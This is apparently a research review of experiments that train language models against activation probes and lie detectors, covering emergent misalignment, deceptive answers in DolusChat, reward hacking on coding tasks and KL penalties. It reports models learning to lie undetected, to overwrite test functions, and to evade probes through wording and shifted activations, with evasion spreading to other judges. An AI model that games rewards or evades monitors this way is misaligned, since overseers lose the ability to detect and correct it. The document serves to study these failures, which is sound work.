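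Wehner and Fritz's earlier toxicity experiments (2025) used only frozen probes, so they show the effects of using a probe in training in different ways. In these experiments, Gemma-3-1B, a model without alignment training, responded to toxic online comments. About 23% of its responses were toxic before the experiments' training began. In the preference runs, either a text classifier or the probes ranked the responses for DPO. In the supervised runs, the model learned to imitate toxic comments under the probe penalty described earlier.

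| Training | Toxic responses | Held-out probes, AUROC | Fresh probes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The held-out probes came from the original model and were not used in training. After preference training, they worked better when the responses had been chosen using probes rather than the text classifier. This advantage did not appear after supervised training.

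The supervised result agrees with what Libon and colleagues later found for frozen probes. The penalty reduced toxicity by 3 percentage points, which is within the error of a test on 100 prompts. Making the penalty stronger hardly helped. In a separate comparison using ten probes in turn, toxicity was 40% without a penalty, 37% at a penalty weight of 1, and 34% at a weight of 1,000. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered the old probe's scores for both toxic and nontoxic text without changing their order, so that resetting the threshold would recover much of the probe's accuracy.

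Their explanation for the preference result is less convincing. They suggest that training on the probes' rankings encourages a model to keep the features the probes read, since it has to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. But the probes ranked the responses before training began, using the original model's activations. The model was then trained only on pairs of texts, as in the classifier runs, and nothing in the loss depended on its activations.

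The difference could instead come from the labels. Wehner and Fritz counted a response as toxic if the text classifier scored it at 0.5 or more, and the same classifier chose the preferred responses in the first run. Training against the classifier may have left mainly borderline cases above the threshold, which would be harder for any probe to separate from the rest. Testing all the probes on one fixed set of labeled texts would show whether the model's representation had changed or only its responses. The experiment also used a single random seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy.

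### How long a fixed target lasts

A fixed target inside the model doesn't always fail as quickly as Libon and colleagues' frozen probes did. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, about 40% of its answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned, up from none.

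They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into tens of thousands of separate features, and kept 20 features that passed a test in both directions. Strengthening such a feature's effect in the original model had to cause misbehavior, and reversing it in the misaligned model had to reduce misbehavior. They then repeated the financial training with a penalty on these features. For a feature whose increase goes with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

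$$\max\big(0,\; z_{\theta} - z_{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where $z_\theta$ is the feature's strength in the model under training and $z_{\text{base}}$ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original reading the same text. The penalty is zero unless training pushes the feature above its original level. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, it reduced emergent misalignment by 93% at one setting, while the models still learned the narrow habit nearly as well.

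Penalizing random features had no effect, and penalizing those that had merely changed the most during the original misaligned training helped only partly. This supports the earlier suggestion that an intervention test can show which representations are worth training against. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also had an easier task in one respect, because they were preventing a well-behaved model from acquiring a tendency, while Libon and colleagues were trying to remove an existing one.

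However, the misalignment gradually came back with more passes through the data, even under strong penalties. It still came back when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the penalized one, so changes in those layers weren't necessary. Restoring the original model's activations at the penalized layer removed the misalignment, so its cause still passed through that layer. A new search there found other features that could influence the behavior, and adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower in a repeat run. Adding features this way is close to refitting a probe, but the search for what to penalize is much slower and takes more compute.

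The return of the behavior is also a reason for caution about the refitted probes. Libon and colleagues' harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps of 16 answers, or 800 answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty held for at least one pass through their data, which is 5,900 examples. Nobody has shown that a refitted linear probe would keep its effect through a training run of realistic length. Wehner and Fritz note in their review of earlier work that studies designed to make models evade activation monitors have succeeded.

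A longer run could end in a state that none of the fresh linear probes above would catch. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) finds, in theory and in experiments, that a concept under training pressure may stay on the monitored direction, move to another direction that a linear probe can read, or become unreadable to linear probes while later layers still use it. Libon and colleagues' frozen runs resemble the first case with a shifted threshold, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs resemble the second. In the third case, an auditor who fitted a new linear probe would find nothing and might conclude that the model had lost the concept. How often this happens in frontier models is unknown, and the largest model trained against a probe in these experiments is Qwen3-14B.

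## Experiments that use a detector to label or reward responses

A trainer can also use a detector only to judge finished responses, by labeling which of two is better or by giving each one a reward. This puts no direct pressure on the model's activations, but results vary widely. In one set of experiments, the same method produced one model that lied in 8% of its answers and another that lied in 93%, depending on how many lies the detector caught.

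### A lie detector that assists the labelers

Cundy and Gleave, who ran those experiments, built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each gives an AI assistant several facts, including one that someone might want to hide, then a question and two prewritten answers. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies that anything happened and mentions that usage is up 12%. An answer counts as deceptive only if the supplied facts directly contradict it, so the labels don't depend on guesses about what the model believes.

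The setup imitates a company with many cheap reviewers, who prefer lies they don't notice, and a few expensive ones, who recognize lies. Cundy and Gleave fit a logistic regression on the model's middle layer, using true labels for 5% of the data. This detector scored the other answers, and only the ones it flagged went to the expensive reviewers. Cundy and Gleave simulated the reviewers with the formula given earlier, under which an unnoticed lie beats the truth in 73% of comparisons and a caught lie beats it in 12%.

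They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these preferences in two ways. DPO, described earlier, trains the model directly on the fixed pairs. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model fitted to the preferences scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### Detection rate, exploration and the KL penalty

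With GRPO, how often the trained models lied changed abruptly with the detection rate. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers. A run with a 57% detection rate ended with the model lying in 93% of its answers, while a run with a 95% rate reduced lying from the original model's 22% to 8%.

A small change in the detector's threshold can move training from one outcome to the other. A threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers caught about 68% of lies, and one that wrongly flagged 1% caught about 91%. A company that chose the 0.1% threshold to save money on reviews could therefore end up with a model that lies most of the time.

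The strength of the KL penalty mattered most near that boundary. At a 68% detection rate, models trained with a weak penalty lied undetected in about 90% of their answers, while a strong penalty reduced deception toward zero. At a 91% detection rate, the penalty's strength made much less difference. With the weakest penalties, the lies also followed a fixed template, so a person reading a handful of answers would probably have noticed them.

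DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, and changing its KL penalty had no significant effect. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. During GRPO training, the model tries many answers to the same question and can learn from the reward model's scores which kinds of lie succeed, whereas DPO uses only one fixed pair of answers per question. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares two whole algorithms rather than varying exploration alone.

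DPO's result may also be weak evidence of resistance to evasion. At a 57% detection rate, the lie is labeled as the preferred response in about 38% of pairs ($0.43 \times 0.73 + 0.57 \times 0.12$). A model that learned the majority preference would therefore tell the truth, and DPO seems to do something close to this, whereas GRPO found the minority of lies that were rewarded. By the same calculation, the lie would be preferred in most pairs if the detector caught fewer than about 38% of lies, and DPO might well produce a deceptive model in that case. The experiments couldn't test this because the detector caught more than that even at the strictest threshold.

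The detector affects GRPO only through the reward model, so the results also depend on how good the reward model is. Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the exact reward values instead of noisy preferences, which made it better at distinguishing lies the detector catches from lies it misses. With this reward model, GRPO needed a more accurate detector to produce honest models. Improving another part of the training process can therefore mean that a previously adequate detector is no longer accurate enough.

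Almost all the answers from the 93% model scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored far above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. Training had changed the wording only enough to bring the scores below the threshold.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Larger models could make this method more or less safe, because their activations separate lies from truth more cleanly, but their reward models may also learn more precisely which lies the detector misses. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. They used a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that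 every model moved about the same distance from its starting point.

At a 99% detection rate, the share of Llama answers that were deceptive and missed by a fixed detector fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The trend was robust only at detection rates of 80% or more. At lower rates, it was weak for Llama and depended on a single run of the largest model. For Qwen, it was absent at rates of 70% or less.

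Larger models improved partly because they started out more honest. They lied less after the initial fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began, and the KL limit kept them near that starting point. Better reward models don't explain the improvement, since at detection rates of 80% or less, the larger reward models preferred undetected lies more strongly. In most conditions, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preferences had about equal weight in a statistical analysis predicting the final rate of undetected deception. It would therefore be unwise to expect the same improvement from a large model that was already deceptive.

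Hollinsworth and colleagues also refitted the detector to the trained models' own activations. This changed the measured rates of undetected deception by no more than they varied between repeated runs, so training had not simply changed the activations in ways that the old detector missed.

The method worked much worse when the detector was fitted on different data. At a 90% detection rate, a detector fitted on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that detectors fitted on two other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7 to 14% of honest Llama answers, and that detectors fitted on one of those datasets wrongly flagged 43 to 67% of honest Qwen answers.

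These differences affect how many answers the expensive reviewers must read. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 answers are lies. The DolusChat detector for Llama would flag about 1,200 answers for review, and 900 of those would be lies. Checking 1,200 random answers would find about 12 lies. The best of the transferred Qwen detectors would also flag 900 lies, but reviewers would have to read more than 43,000 answers to confirm them. A detector fitted on text from other models had a similar problem on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own writing. When set to catch a high share of lies, it wrongly flagged over half of the truthful answers.

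A cheaper version drops the expensive reviewers and rejects every flagged answer. Cundy and Gleave had warned that false alarms would then penalize honest answers and give the reward model extra information about the detector. In their preliminary runs, deception rose again at the highest detection rates, though one run caused much of that rise. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the cheaper version performed about as well as the full one, with 10 to 20% undetected deception at detection rates of 90% or more. It still performed well with a transferred detector that wrongly flagged up to about half of honest answers. I would still hesitate to rely on the cheaper version, because penalizing honest answers could have a larger effect on tasks where answer quality matters as well as honesty.

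DolusChat is also an easy setting for other monitors. The facts that expose each lie are in the prompt, so a language model can detect the lie by reading the conversation, without access to activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect such a monitor to do better than their probes. The experiments don't cover lies about information that only the model has, where reading activations would be most useful.

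### Rewards for correcting mistakes

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for correcting its own hallucinations. Their method, tested on Gemma-3-12B-IT, has four steps:

1. One probe marks passages that make a checkable claim, and a second estimates the chance that each claim is false.
2. When the second probe fires, a separate prompt asks the model to keep the claim, retract it or correct it.
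3. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, estimate the chance that the response resolved the problem. During training, they read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the response.
4. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance, which the original model assigns by judging the text.

Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the data used to fit the probes, checking the facts with web search. Prasad and colleagues estimate that calling Gemini for every reward would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, compared with roughly $3,800 for the probes.

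The main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations, requires running the probes after training as well. The probes check the model's text as it writes, the model generates 32 candidate interventions for each flagged claim, and the probes help select the best one to insert. Without this process, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Inserted corrections made the model's later claims more accurate, which accounted for another 35 percentage points of the reduction, and the corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13.

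Without reinforcement learning, the original model hallucinated 31% less when the probes flagged its claims and its own corrections went into the text. More than half of the total reduction could therefore be achieved by monitoring alone. Training rewarded only the corrections, yet the model also made 10% fewer errors in its first attempt. The average number of claims stayed at about 63 per answer, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

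The monitoring caught only 56% of all the hallucinations, though about 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations. The model properly handled 58% of the hallucinations that the monitoring caught. Gemini also graded the final results with much the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels, so a systematic mistake in its fact-checking could affect both the labels and the grades. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

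After training, they checked whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. The share of hallucinations that the model fixed or retracted was about the same whether the probes chose interventions using the trained model's activations or the original model's. This was a single run, and it tested whether the probes still selected good interventions, not whether their scores were still accurate as probabilities. The result is still useful because an operator can run the probes on the trained model and discard the frozen copy of the original.

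Prasad and colleagues conclude from this that changing behavior was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment doesn't support that comparison, because changing representations alone could not earn any reward with a frozen copy. A fair comparison would have to let the model earn reward by changing either one.

### Selecting for a signal that doesn't measure success

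A reward based on internal features can fail even when nobody updates the model. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a simulated test with Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot. In a small pilot, some of the model's sparse autoencoder features were associated with success. The experimenters then sampled several action sequences and chose the one with the highest reward based on those features.

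The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed only one of four episodes with them, the same as with random selection. It completed all four with the unmodified controller, and three when the experimenters used their sampling procedure without the feature reward. Four episodes are too few to show that the reward made performance worse, but the results give some reason to doubt that a feature is a useful target just because it is associated with success.

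Prasad and colleagues had much better results selecting among samples with probes. The untrained model generated 256 possible corrections per hallucination, and the probes chose successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when asked to rate its own corrections. The probes probably worked better than the robot's features because they were fitted on labels for the desired outcome, whether the correction resolved the error, while the robot's features only tended to occur in successful episodes.

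### Probes that read the model in training

Running a second copy of a large model for every reward takes a lot of compute, so a developer may prefer to read the activations that the model being trained has already computed. *Steering RL Training*, a blog post, tested this kind of reward on programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could pass by solving a problem or by replacing the function that ran the tests. It almost never tried to replace the function before training, but after training without a monitor, it cheated this way in 79% of its answers.

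Penalizing answers that a probe flagged reduced cheating to 0% in all three runs, even though the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training. An artificial monitor that had access to the correct labels but gave the wrong one 10% of the time did worse, with 15% cheating on average. The post suggests that the probe might have detected an earlier sign of cheating.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, extended the experiment to ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps, with less encouraging results. They fitted their standard probe on data from other tasks, as a developer unaware of the loophole would have to. Most runs trained with this probe still ended in cheating. This time, artificial monitors with random errors did as well as or better than real monitors that started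 out at least as accurate. A probe makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so a model can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors.

To find out how the models evaded the probe, Wong and colleagues compared the probe's scores on the original and trained models' activations for the same answers, similar to the test described earlier for locating obfuscation. The models first evaded the probe through the wording of their answers. Their activations changed later, after cheating was already common.

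This second change is surprising because the usual policy gradient has no term that rewards it. Perhaps an update that makes low-scoring answers more likely also strengthens the internal states that accompany them, which would lower the probe's score on other text too. Ordinary drift is a less likely cause, because the scores didn't shift when Wong and colleagues trained on the same problems but discarded flagged answers instead of penalizing them. Some of these runs still ended in cheating because the answers were worded in ways the probe didn't flag.

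A probe fitted on cheating answers from the same environment did suppress cheating, as the earlier blog post had found. But when Wong and colleagues used it in runs with a new random ordering of the data, its scores on the trained models' activations fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary probe's scores had shifted by 0.24. A model can therefore behave well throughout training and still end up with activations on which the probe is less accurate. The scores did not shift when Wong and colleagues repeated the exact runs that had supplied the probe's data, but developers can rarely afford to train a large model twice.

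Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but were weakly associated with larger shifts in the activations. Under the strongest version, which doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with models that gave only incorrect answers.

Evasion can also spread to monitors that played no part in training. Wong and colleagues trained some models against a language model that judged the text, and its accuracy fell by 43% during three of these runs. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30 to 34%. Keeping a monitor out of training therefore doesn't always protect it from evasion, though these judges read text, so the result doesn't show whether evasion would spread between activation probes. Wong and colleagues note that stronger or better-prompted judges might have lost less accuracy.

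### How easy the honest answer is to find

Detector accuracy is only part of the explanation in the programming experiment, because the reward values also matter. A passing solution earns 3 points, code that runs earns another 0.5, and the standard penalty is 3. If a monitor makes random errors 10% of the time, cheating earns an average of $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ points. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more, averaging $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$ points.

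At the start of training, however, the model solved only about 20% of the problems, so an honest attempt also earned 0.8 on average and the monitor gave the model no incentive to be honest. On an easier set of problems, where the model initially solved 49%, an honest attempt would earn about 1.67 on average. A cheating answer that reliably evades the monitor earns 3.5, more than honest work in any of these cases.

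Wong and colleagues tested easier problems directly. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones. When cheating appeared on the easy problems, it began about 70 steps later. Easier problems also reduced cheating when a probe or judge supplied a penalty.

Models may learn an easier behavior even when it earns less reward. In a medical version of the experiment, the model received 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. It still learned to agree with patients too often, presumably because agreeing takes less knowledge than making a diagnosis. Using easier questions, making the probe more sensitive and discarding flagged answers together reduced this behavior to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. The same approach reduced hallucination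 by only 9 percentage points when the model wrote biographies. The probe had detected 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

The main designs differ on several of these points at once:

| Design | Honest way to earn reward | Detector's accuracy | What the detector reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detector labels answers, then GRPO | Easy, but an unnoticed lie earns more | Catches 57% or 95% of lies | Original model | 93% or 8% of answers deceptive |
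| Probes grade corrections | Easy, since the model can retract a claim | AUROC of 0.88 for both reward probes | Frozen copy of the original | 10% fewer hallucinations, or 58% with the probes still running |
| Probe from other tasks penalizes cheating on code | Hard, with about 20% of problems solved at first | Misses patterns that training can find | Model in training | Most runs end in cheating |
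| Robot features rank possible actions | Already known, since the controller succeeds unaided | Associated with success in a small pilot | Unchanged model | One of four episodes completed |

Prasad and colleagues probably succeeded in good part because the model could retract a claim, which only required it to admit that it might be wrong. The frozen copy also protected the probes, but it couldn't have ensured good behavior. Cundy and Gleave used the original model's activations too, and most of their GRPO models still learned to lie when the detector missed too much. In the programming experiment, the model evaded detection through its wording before its activations shifted, so a frozen copy might have kept the probe usable for later audits without preventing the cheating. Training the same model twice on those problems, once with a frozen copy and once without, would test this.

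## What the KL measurements say about cost

Training a model to be easier to monitor can make its ordinary answers worse. The most detailed KL measurements, by Obeso and colleagues, suggest that this effect can be small. Their adapters for Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of the improvement in detection with about 4% of the KL divergence. But average KL can be low even when the model's answers to rare prompts change a lot, and it provides little information about the model's activations.

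### The two directions of KL

Per-token KL is the divergence introduced earlier, averaged over all the positions in a text. If $p_t(v)$ is the fine-tuned model's probability for token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the original's, then over $T$ positions

$$\text{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{original}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}.$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives KL(original‖new), which is sensitive to different changes. Suppose the original model gives some token a one-in-a-million chance and fine-tuning raises it to 10%. At that position, KL(new‖original) is 1.06 nats and KL(original‖new) is 0.105 nats. If fine-tuning instead lowers a token from 10% to one in a million, the two values swap. KL(new‖original) is therefore better for detecting behaviors the model gained in fine-tuning, and KL(original‖new) for detecting those it lost.

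Obeso and colleagues use KL(new‖original), while Libon and colleagues use KL(original‖new).

The choice of text also affects the measurement. Per-token values add up to the KL between whole responses only if the text comes from the model whose probabilities are used as weights. Obeso and colleagues weight by the fine-tuned model's probabilities but use the original model's answers to 750 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests. Their totals are therefore a rough guide. If the fine-tuned model would have started an answer differently, the measurement includes the change at that token but not the text the model would have written after it.

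KL can be used as a penalty during training or measured afterward. A penalty applies only to the text it is computed on, and the optimizer directly tries to lower KL on that text. Measuring KL on other prompts shows whether the model stays close to the original there too. Obeso and colleagues apply a KL penalty while training on answers to factual questions, then measure KL on Arena-Hard.

Libon and colleagues use KL only as a penalty and judge how much training degrades the model by test scores. In their harmfulness runs, each training step compares the models on 16 reference answers from a fixed pool of 1,000 harmless exchanges. The penalty's weight is 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. These weights are a poor guide to how much a model changed, because their effect depends on the size of the probe loss they are balanced against.

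### What better detection cost in Llama-3.1-8B

The table shows how Obeso and colleagues' adapters affect the model's performance under different penalties. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared each model's Arena-Hard answers with the original model's, so 50% means equal quality. MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning, and AUROC measures hallucination detection on LongFact. A weight of 0.5 means the penalty and the probe's loss count equally.

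| Setup | KL per token, nats | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.8535 |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.8938 |
| Adapters, text-prediction loss, weight 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.8938 |
| Adapters, text-prediction loss, weight 0.5 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.8880 |
| Adapters, KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
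| Adapters, KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

Without a KL penalty, the adapters raised AUROC by 0.040, but the model lost most comparisons with the original and scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU. With a KL weight of 0.5, AUROC still rose by 0.036 and neither quality measure fell.

Over a 500-token answer, 0.0046 nats per token adds up to about 2.3 nats, and 0.1048 adds up to about 52. If the same averages held on text that the fine-tuned models write themselves, a typical answer from the model with the strong KL penalty would be about 10 times as likely under that model as under the original. For the model without a penalty, the factor would be more than $10^{22}$.

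By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any set of next tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$ at any position. Applying the same formula to the average KL gives a limit on the average difference. The limits here are about 0.05 with the strong KL penalty and 0.23 without any penalty.

The true shifts may be much smaller than these limits. When fine-tuning moves two tokens from 50% each to 60% and 40%, the shift and the limit are both 0.10. When it raises one token from one in a million to 1%, the shift is 0.01 but the limit is 0.20. Even small shifts compound, though. If the shift really were 0.05 at every position, the original and fine-tuned models would write different tokens after about 20 tokens on average, even if they were sampled to agree as often as possible. A low KL therefore doesn't mean the fine-tuned model will write the same answer as the original.

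The 52.8% win rate is weak evidence that the adapters improved the model. The reported intervals of about 2 points either way cover only the sampling of comparisons. At a KL weight of 0.9999, training does almost nothing except match the original, yet the win rate was 46.3% rather than about 50%, so differences of 3 or 4 points are probably noise. The recovery from 36% is much larger, and all five KL weights of 0.5 or more produced win rates between 46% and 53%.

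KL measures change, whether or not the change is harmful. Adding either penalty at a weight of 0.01 halved the KL but didn't improve the win rate. Raising the weight on the text-prediction loss from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the KL slightly, while the win rate rose by 13 points and MMLU by almost 5.

The text-prediction loss is a poor way to keep KL low because it rewards a model for predicting the exact token that appears in the training text. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the text contains the first. As the new model moves all its probability to that token, the text-prediction loss falls from 0.69 nats toward zero, while KL(new‖original) rises from zero toward 0.69. A KL penalty is lowest when the model keeps both tokens at 50%. Obeso and colleagues found that stronger text-prediction penalties sometimes increased KL through this kind of overfitting, and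 they recommend the KL penalty.

### Extra loss is a different measure

Dingeto reports how much RECAP increases text-prediction loss. He trains a second model on the same data without the added heads, then subtracts its loss on held-out text from the RECAP model's loss.

In the small synthetic-story models, training for readability raised the loss by 0.001 nats per token. These stories follow templates and are so predictable that the models' average loss was about 0.27 nats, so the figure doesn't transfer easily to ordinary text. On Pythia-160M, making 64 words readable raised the loss by 0.010 nats on average over three pairs of runs. The 95% interval runs from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true effect could be zero or about a 3% increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). Making 512 words readable raised the loss by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, a 15 to 22% increase in perplexity.

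The number of words may not explain all of that difference, because Dingeto also gave the heads ten times as much weight in the 512-word runs. Crowding is still a plausible cause, since the model had to keep 512 facts readable in a 768-entry vector. Single runs are too noisy to show how the cost depends on the weight. With 64 words and the unbalanced loss, the cost was 0.064 at a weight of 1.0, 0.027 at 0.3, 0.052 at 0.1 and −0.003 at 0.03.

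Extra loss measures how much worse one model predicts real text than another, so it can be negative, as it is here. KL divergence instead measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and it can never be negative. Suppose two tokens are equally common in real text at some position. The control model gives them 60% and 40%, and the RECAP model gives them 40% and 60%. Both models have the same loss, so the extra loss is zero, but the KL between them is 0.081 nats.

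*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) explains that the extra loss equals KL(reference‖new) in the special case where the reference model itself generates the text. Dingeto used natural text for Pythia. His reference was a model that had received the same 500 million tokens of further training, not the original Pythia. This separates the effect of the heads from that of ordinary training, whereas KL from the original would combine the two. It also means that RECAP's 0.010 doesn't represent twice as much degradation as the 0.0046 that Obeso and colleagues measured.

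RECAP also requires extra computation after the first training run, because the trainer has to keep the heads. In one run, Dingeto applied the heads' loss only at every tenth step, which preserved most of the readability with about a tenth of the extra computation. He did not measure how this affected text prediction.

### A minimum score on capability tests

Libon and colleagues limit the loss of capability by requiring a minimum test score. After every training step, they test the model on MMLU, school mathematics problems and instruction following, then average the scores relative to the original model's. They choose the least harmful or most honest checkpoint among those that keep at least 95% of the original average.

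This rule measures something users care about more directly than KL does, but the tests are small (285 MMLU questions, 100 mathematics problems and 100 instructions). For the Llama model, a 5% loss is about 3 percentage points, which is roughly the standard error of the average score. Comparing both models on the same questions reduces the noise somewhat, but choosing among dozens of checkpoints makes it more likely that a damaged model passes by luck. Because the rule averages the three scores, a model can also lose 15% on one test and still pass if the other two don't change.

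Such a rule can miss a drop in quality, because a model can evidently still know the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing noticeably worse responses. Obeso and colleagues' adapters with a text-prediction weight of 0.01 kept just over 95% of the original MMLU score, yet their win rate was only 34%.

### What an average hides

A fine-tuned model could have a low average KL and still behave very differently from the original on a few prompts. Suppose the KL is 5 nats per token on one prompt in 10,000 and zero on the rest. At 5 nats, the fine-tuned model might be certain of tokens that the original gives less than a 1% chance. Such prompts would add only 0.0005 nats per token to the average, about a ninth of the KL that Obeso and colleagues measured with the strong penalty. A random set of 750 test prompts would have a 93% chance of containing none of them.

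Rare answers to ordinary prompts are just as easy to miss. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a model that behaves like the original except that it gives a particular answer a small share $\alpha$ of the time. If the original gives that answer with a much smaller probability $q$, the KL over whole responses is approximately

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{q}.$$

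An answer that the original model gives once in a million times and the new model gives 1% of the time contributes about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence, or less than 0.0002 nats per token over 500 tokens. If this one change accounted for all 2.3 nats in the earlier example, the new model could give the answer about a fifth of the time. Nothing suggests that Obeso and colleagues' adapters did this, and a change that frequent would probably have affected the win rate, but the average KL alone doesn't rule it out.

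KL penalties are also a common safeguard against faulty rewards, and a strong KL penalty reduced lying in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Some policies then get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than it.

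Suppose, for example, that the original model's reward exceeds any large value $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so it exceeds a million with probability $10^{-12}$. Raising that probability to $10^{-5}$ adds about 10 to the average reward but produces a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.00015 nats. If the reward instead has a light tail, exceeding $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the probability of exceeding a million to $10^{-5}$ produces a divergence of about 10 nats.

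Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also think training might well not reach one of these extreme policies. Their proof has limited relevance to most monitors in this field, because a probe score between 0 and 1 can't contain an enormous error. A trainer who rewards the unbounded score before it is converted to that range loses this protection. Even bounded scores don't prevent ordinary evasion.

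A KL penalty also makes a model only as safe as its reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a reference model trained to imitate a trusted person or system (the trusted policy). Imitation training makes KL(trusted‖reference) small, but a model close to the reference can still be far from the trusted policy.

For example, suppose the trusted policy takes a harmful action once in a trillion times, and the imitator, whose predictions are less certain, gives it a chance of one in a thousand. The KL from the trusted policy to the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. A fine-tuned model that takes the action 10% of the time is 0.37 nats from the imitator but 2.4 nats from the trusted policy. The paper finds that preventing a model from reaching nearly maximal reward requires a fairly tight KL limit, and that more imitation data loosens this requirement extremely slowly.

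*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends another measure, the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_v p(v)^2/q(v) - 1$, which grows much faster than KL when a model does something the original almost never does. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100 but a KL of less than 0.1. In the paper's five test environments, chi-squared penalties often prevented reward hacking better than KL penalties did. Both measures are averages over the test prompts, so neither would detect the change if the test set contained none of the affected prompts.

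*Correlated Proxies* also finds that similar actions can lead to different outcomes. In its glucose-control experiment, limiting changes in glucose levels avoids a problem that limiting changes in individual actions may not. An agent that edits files or sends messages could have the same problem, since one changed token in a command may add very little to the KL but greatly change what happens afterward.

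### Low output KL and changed activations

Per-token KL compares only next-token probabilities, so it doesn't measure changes in activations directly. But if two models give exactly the same probabilities, then under fairly mild conditions one model's last-layer vectors are provably an invertible linear transformation of the other's. A newly trained linear probe could then work equally well on either model, although a probe trained on one might need adjusting to work on the other.

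This guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are only close. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation relates their last-layer vectors.

Their construction starts with a model that gives each possible output its own direction. Each input's vector lies closest to the direction of its most likely output. They then rearrange the directions and move the input vectors along with them, so each input keeps its most likely output but has different neighbors. The rearrangement changes only the probabilities of the unlikely outputs. As the model becomes more confident, those probabilities shrink toward zero and so does the KL, but the arrangement of the vectors differs from the original just as much.

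In their 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues show that a small KL does limit the difference if no token's probability is too close to zero. The limit applies to the squared distance between the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If $\tau$ is the smallest probability that either model gives any token, the squared distance is at most

$$\frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\text{KL}.$$

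If the smallest probability is one in a billion, the factor in front of the KL is about 1.7 trillion, so the limit is useless in practice.

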